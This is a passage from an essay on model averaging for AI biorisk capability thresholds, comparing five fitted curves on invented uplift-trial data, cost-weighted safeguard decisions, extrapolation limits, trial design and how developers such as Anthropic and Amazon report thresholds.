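| Linear | 19% | 29% (12% to 46%) | 111 | 71 |
| Probit | 20% | 41% (14% to 72%) | 79 | 57 |
| Logit | 20% | 45% (15% to 79%) | 75 | 55 |
| Complementary log-log | 20% | 49% (15% to 94%) | 72 | 54 |
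| Log | 20% | 57% (15% to over 100%) | 70 | 53 |

For every curve, the upper end of the interval for the crossing score is beyond 100, the top of the test.

A shorter report gives only the average of the five curves. At a score of 76, they predict success rates of 28%, 37%, 41%, 44% and 49%, which average 40%, so the equally weighted curve crosses the 40% threshold there. A reader who sees only "crosses at 76" will probably think a model scoring 70 is safe, and will not learn that one curve has already crossed by 70 or that the data are too limited to rule out a crossing in the fifties.

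An envelope gives the range across the five best fits, which is 29% to 57% for the success rate at 80. For the crossing score, the range is 70 to never, because the straight line doesn't reach 40% anywhere on a 100-point test. The envelope doesn't show that the other four curves all cross between 70 and 79. It also leaves out parametric uncertainty.

The table avoids most of these faults, but it gives no single answer, so readers can pick the row that suits them. None of the three formats shows what an omitted curve would have predicted.

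Draper said that such reports should at least show each model's prediction beside its weight, so that readers can judge whether the combined result is sensible. Andrew Gelman and Xiao-Li Meng, who commented on Draper's paper, added that learning how conclusions depend on assumptions is often a goal in itself, and the combined result alone doesn't show this. The table meets Draper's minimum, and the average and the envelope could go underneath it as two more rows.

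European food regulators ask for a fuller report, with the raw counts at every dose, the chosen level of effect and the reason for it, the software version, any departure from default settings, the models and priors, and plots of all the fits (More et al.). A developer could publish the same things for a capability threshold. It should also state the scale of the proxy score and the date on which it fixed the set of candidate curves, since an analyst who chooses curves after seeing the new model's score can pick those that give the desired result.

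### Why crossing scores should not be averaged

Averaging the five crossing scores gives 81 instead of 76. The straight line's crossing at 111 raises the average, even though it means only that the line never reaches the threshold on this test. Recording it as 100 gives an average of 79. Dropping the line lowers the average to 74, but ignores the one candidate curve that never reaches the threshold.

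The logistic curve that levels off at 30% never crosses the threshold, so including it leaves the average crossing score undefined. The success rates can still be averaged, and adding that curve with equal weight moves the averaged curve's crossing from 76 to about 79.

Toxicologists have faced a milder form of this problem. Some of their software averaged the curves and then read the benchmark dose from the result, while other methods averaged the doses from the separate curves. More and colleagues report that averaging the curves worked better, probably because extreme doses distort an average of doses. A median is also safe, since a curve that never crosses the threshold can count as the highest value. The median of the five crossing scores is 75.

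### Probability for curves that nobody listed

All these figures depend on the assumption that the true curve resembles one of the five candidates. An analyst might want to reserve 10% of the weight for curves outside that set. Draper considered how to do this and concluded that the problem has no solution, because nobody can say how much probability to set aside or where to put it.

In the invented data, if the success rate never falls as the score rises, an unlisted curve could put the rate at a score of 80 anywhere from about 20%, the rate at the last anchor, to 100%. With 10% of the weight on "other", the average at 80 is 42% if the analyst assigns "other" the bottom of that range and 50% if the analyst assigns it the top. The analyst has to choose a value for "other" because the data don't determine one.

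Draper quotes the statistician George Barnard, who thought that when we make a decision we have to act as though our list were complete, while staying open to later evidence that it was not. A threshold report could apply this by naming the results that would make its author withdraw it. One such result would be a success rate above 35% in a trial of a model that scores 60, because none of the five curves predicts more than 29% at that score.

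### Averages or envelopes

The main argument for averaging is that it produces probabilities, which are needed to calculate a decision's expected loss. In the discussion of Draper's paper, Peter Donnelly argued that this loss usually depends on how uncertain we are, so presenting only the conclusions of several models leaves out information the decision-maker needs.

David Cox objected to this approach. His 1988 report on the future of AIDS in England and Wales showed forecasts from 11 models, with two pages on their strengths and weaknesses. He asked where prior probabilities for those models would have come from, and thought they might have lent the report "an air of bogus quantification". His objection is stronger for the five anchors, because their weights are almost identical to the equal priors they started with. A reader who sees "20%" beside the log curve may mistake it for a finding.

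John Tukey objected that an average over models depends on how many of each kind the analyst lists. Suppose one acceptable model gives wide limits and several others give narrow ones. The average becomes narrower if the analyst lists twelve narrow models instead of three, even though the data are the same. Tukey would base the decision on an envelope instead, choosing the models in advance, dropping any that the data make unreasonable, and taking the worst of what remains.

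Draper answered each of them. He said near-duplicate models should share one prior weight, or the analyst should drop all but one. On Cox's forecasts, he replied that overspending on AIDS would have harmed people with other illnesses, and that a government that plans for the worst case of every problem at once will run out of money. He also argued that if statisticians only list the models, decision-makers will fall back on intuition, which may do worse than rough probabilities.

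Adding a curve can also make the worst case worse, but never better. With the earlier curve that follows the logit fit to the last anchor and then climbs to 90%, the envelope at 80 runs from 29% to at least 90%. An analyst who averages the curves can give that one a weight of 1%, which raises the estimate at 80 by about half a percentage point, but should state in the report that the weight is a judgement about laboratories and novices.

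I would therefore include both in a report. If they lead to the same decision, nobody has to settle the argument about weights. If they don't, the reader knows that the decision depends on a judgement the trials can't support.

### A decision with unequal costs

Suppose another model scores 65. Its predicted success rate is below 40% under all five curves, so a report of best estimates would class it as below the threshold.

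To calculate a probability, we can assume that the sampling error in each fit's estimate is normally distributed on the scale where that fit's curve is a straight line.

| Curve | Success rate at 65 | Probability that the true rate exceeds 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 24% | 0.6% |
| Probit | 29% | 17% |
| Logit | 31% | 24% |
| Complementary log-log | 32% | 30% |
| Log | 34% | 36% |
| Average | 30% | 21% |

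Let a false alarm, meaning stronger safeguards on a model that doesn't need them, cost 1 unit. Let a missed alarm, meaning no safeguards on a model that does, cost M units. If P is the probability that the model is over the threshold, the expected cost is P × M without safeguards and (1 − P) × 1 with them. Safeguards are the cheaper choice when

P > 1 / (1 + M)

If M is 10, the developer should add safeguards whenever P is above about 9%. The averaged probability is 21%, so the developer should add them even though every curve's best estimate is below the threshold. Releasing the model without safeguards has an expected loss of 2.1, compared with 0.8 for adding them. The averaged probability passes 9% at a score of about 59, which is 17 points below the averaged curve's crossing score. A developer given only the crossing score would therefore add safeguards much too late.

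An analyst who distrusts the weights can compare worst cases. The highest expected cost under any of the five curves is 3.6 without safeguards (from the log curve) and 1.0 with them (from the straight line), so this comparison also favours safeguards.

The two methods disagree only when M is between about 2.8 and 3.7, where the average favours release and the worst case favours safeguards. Both favour release at lower values of M and safeguards at higher ones. Most people would consider wrongly releasing a model that helps with a dangerous pathogen far more than four times as bad as a delay, so the choice of method would probably not matter for this model.

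The average is sensitive to which curves are in the candidate set, as Tukey objected. If M is 5, the cut-off is 17%. Adding three more nearly straight curves, with all curves weighted equally, lowers the averaged probability from 21% to 14%, which changes the recommendation from safeguards to release.

Draper also pointed out that such decisions rarely have to be final. A government unsure how many AIDS hospitals it would need could build facilities suitable for several uses and reassess the need in three years. Likewise, a developer can add safeguards while it runs a trial, so that a false alarm leads to only a few months of unnecessary safeguards.

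### Limits on how far a claim may reach

Another approach is to forbid long extrapolations. Under the strictest rule, a developer may claim that a model lacks a capability only if the model's score is within the observed range. This claim can be made without a link function. If success never falls as the score rises, no model scoring 50 or less can have a higher success rate than the top anchor. Eight successes among 40 people put that rate below about 33%, with 95% confidence, so every such model is below the 40% threshold.

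This rule is too strict for many developers, since a new model will often score above all the old ones. A looser rule allows claims up to a stated distance beyond the last anchor. Any such distance implies a limit on how steep the curve can be. If the success rate rises by at most k percentage points for each point of score, the earliest possible crossing is

last anchor's score + (threshold − upper bound at the last anchor) / k

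Between neighbouring anchors, the observed rate never rises by more than half a percentage point per point of score. If that also held above a score of 50, no model scoring below about 64 could be over the threshold. If the curve could be twice as steep, that cutoff would drop to about 57. The fitted logit curve is nearly that steep where it reaches 40%, so allowing for twice the observed slope is not overly cautious.

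Writing the rule this way shows how much a larger trial would help. With 400 people at the last anchor instead of 40, and the same 20% success rate, the upper bound would fall to about 24% and the limit for the steeper case would rise from 57 to 66. The developer could then clear stronger models without a new trial.

A developer could instead stop at the score where the candidate curves differ by more than, say, five percentage points. That score is also about 57 here. This rule is easier to apply but weaker, because how closely the curves agree depends on which ones the analyst listed. Any rule stated in score points also needs a fixed scale.

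A limit also needs a rule for what happens when it is exceeded. Cases beyond the regulators' cut-offs for benchmark doses go to experts, and More et al. still require the report to include the full interval if the experts decide to use another number. For a model beyond the limit, the natural default is for the developer to either run a trial or add the safeguards.

### Where to put the next anchor

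If a developer can afford one more trial, it has to decide which model to test. Suppose the logit curve is true, with success probability p at some score, and the straight line predicts q there. A trial with n participants then raises the log-likelihood of the logit curve relative to the line by, on average,

n × [p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The table gives this figure for 40 participants.

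| Score of the new anchor | Logit curve | Straight line | Expected gain in log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 19% | 0.03 |
| 60 | 27% | 22% | 0.3 |
| 70 | 35% | 26% | 0.9 |
| 80 | 45% | 29% | 2.2 |
| 90 | 54% | 33% | 4.0 |

Together, the five existing anchors separate the two curves by less than 0.1. A single trial at 80 would separate them by over 20 times as much, while repeating the trial at 50 would add almost no separation.

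These figures overstate the value of the new trial because they keep the fitted line fixed. In practice the analyst would refit the line, which would tilt upward toward the new result. After refitting, the total gap with an anchor at 80 is only about 1.0, so the data would be less than three times as probable under the logit curve. Even with unlimited participants at 80, the gap would rise to only about 1.7, because the five small anchors can't fix the other end of the line.

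Statisticians have a theory for this. Dette, Melas and Shpilev (2012), in *T-optimal designs for discrimination between two polynomial models*, trace it to a paper that Atkinson and Fedorov published in 1975. Atkinson and Fedorov assumed that one model was true and looked for the set of test points at which the rival would fit as badly as possible even after the analyst had chosen its best coefficients. They called such a design T-optimal. Their criterion used squared differences, which suit measurements with normal errors. Tommasi (2024), in *Optimally discriminating designs*, describes a version for other kinds of data, including successes and failures. It maximizes

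min over θ₂ of Σᵢ ξᵢ × KL(f₁(xᵢ), f₂(xᵢ, θ₂))

Here ξᵢ is the share of participants tested at score xᵢ, f₁ is the model assumed true, and f₂ is the rival model with coefficients θ₂. KL, the bracketed term in the formula above, is the expected gain in log-likelihood per participant.

The weakness is that the analyst has to assume one of the models is true before running the experiment meant to choose between them. *Robust Discrimination Designs* describes a stepwise remedy that Hunter and Reiner proposed in 1965. The analyst fits both models to the data so far, makes the next observation where their predictions differ most, then refits and repeats. For the logit curve and the line, that means testing the highest-scoring AI model available.

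Spreading the participants evenly can waste most of the observations. *Designing Test Information and Test Information in Design* (2019) gives an example in which the choice is between the probit and complementary log-log links, and both curves rise from 0 to 1 over a short stretch. More and colleagues show that a wider range of doses helps distinguish the curves. They used noise-free data from an exponential curve, and as they raised the highest dose, the best fits of the rival curves moved further from the true one.

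A developer, though, needs the curve only to estimate the rate for the model under assessment. An anchor at 80 requires a model that scores 80, and the model under assessment may be the only one that does. Testing it would measure the rate directly, without extrapolation. With 40 participants, the 95% interval would be roughly 29% to 60% if the true rate were 45%, and narrowing it to five points either way would take almost 400. The trial would also extend the observed range to 80, so the estimate for the next model that scores 70 would be an interpolation.

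*Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) mentions compound designs, which divide the effort between telling models apart and estimating their coefficients. These seem better suited to this problem, since a developer needs to know the success rate near the threshold more than which curve is correct.

### What developers publish

No 2025 or 2026 risk report or safety case seems to be known for stating the curve that a proxy threshold is based on, although such a statement could have gone unnoticed in a technical chapter. The reasons developers give most prominently are pass marks, comparisons between models and expert judgement.

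Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rates the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel ones as low "but with substantial uncertainty". These phrases express uncertainty, but they don't give the probability a reader needs to weigh missed alarms against false ones. If a missed alarm is ten times as bad as a false one, the decision changes at a probability of 9%, and a reader can't tell whether "low" means more or less than that.

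Anthropic's earlier decision about Claude Opus 4 resembles a worst-case rule. The company said it had added stronger protections as a precaution, because better test results meant it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons. Ho and Berg asked how exactly it had reached that conclusion in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

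Anthropic has since used Opus 4 as a reference point, according to *Rewriting Threshold Classification under Uncertainty*, an analysis of the company's wording. Models with similar or greater general capabilities get the same safeguards, and the company reserves expensive uplift trials for weaker models near the boundary. This rule needs no link function, only the assumption that a more capable model is at least as dangerous. That assumption could fail, because a model could be weaker than Opus 4 in general and still be better at biology.

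Outside reviewers have criticized the heavy reliance on judgement. In the February report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the work of its entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, since the model had saturated most of the relevant tests. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about that risk. Fitting a curve would not have helped, because the scores were so close to the maximum.

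The later *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agreed that the model was probably below Anthropic's second biology threshold. But it found the evidence largely subjective and warned that evaluations this shallow would be inadequate for more powerful models. It asked for an independent assessor with access to the unpublished data.

Most developers may have had no data to fit a curve to. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies in July 2025 and listed a human uplift trial for only one, Anthropic.

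Amazon has come closest to publishing a full decision rule, though for a trial, not a proxy. Gupta and colleagues fixed in advance who counts as a non-expert, which stages of an attack a plan must cover, and what makes a difference between groups a "material" uplift. They also separate preliminary screening signals from confirmed findings. Their results support that separation, because the model's instructions were sometimes rated as highly as an expert's in fields where the trial confirmed no material uplift. A developer using instruction quality as its proxy, with an expert's rating as the pass mark, would have raised alarms that the trial did not confirm.
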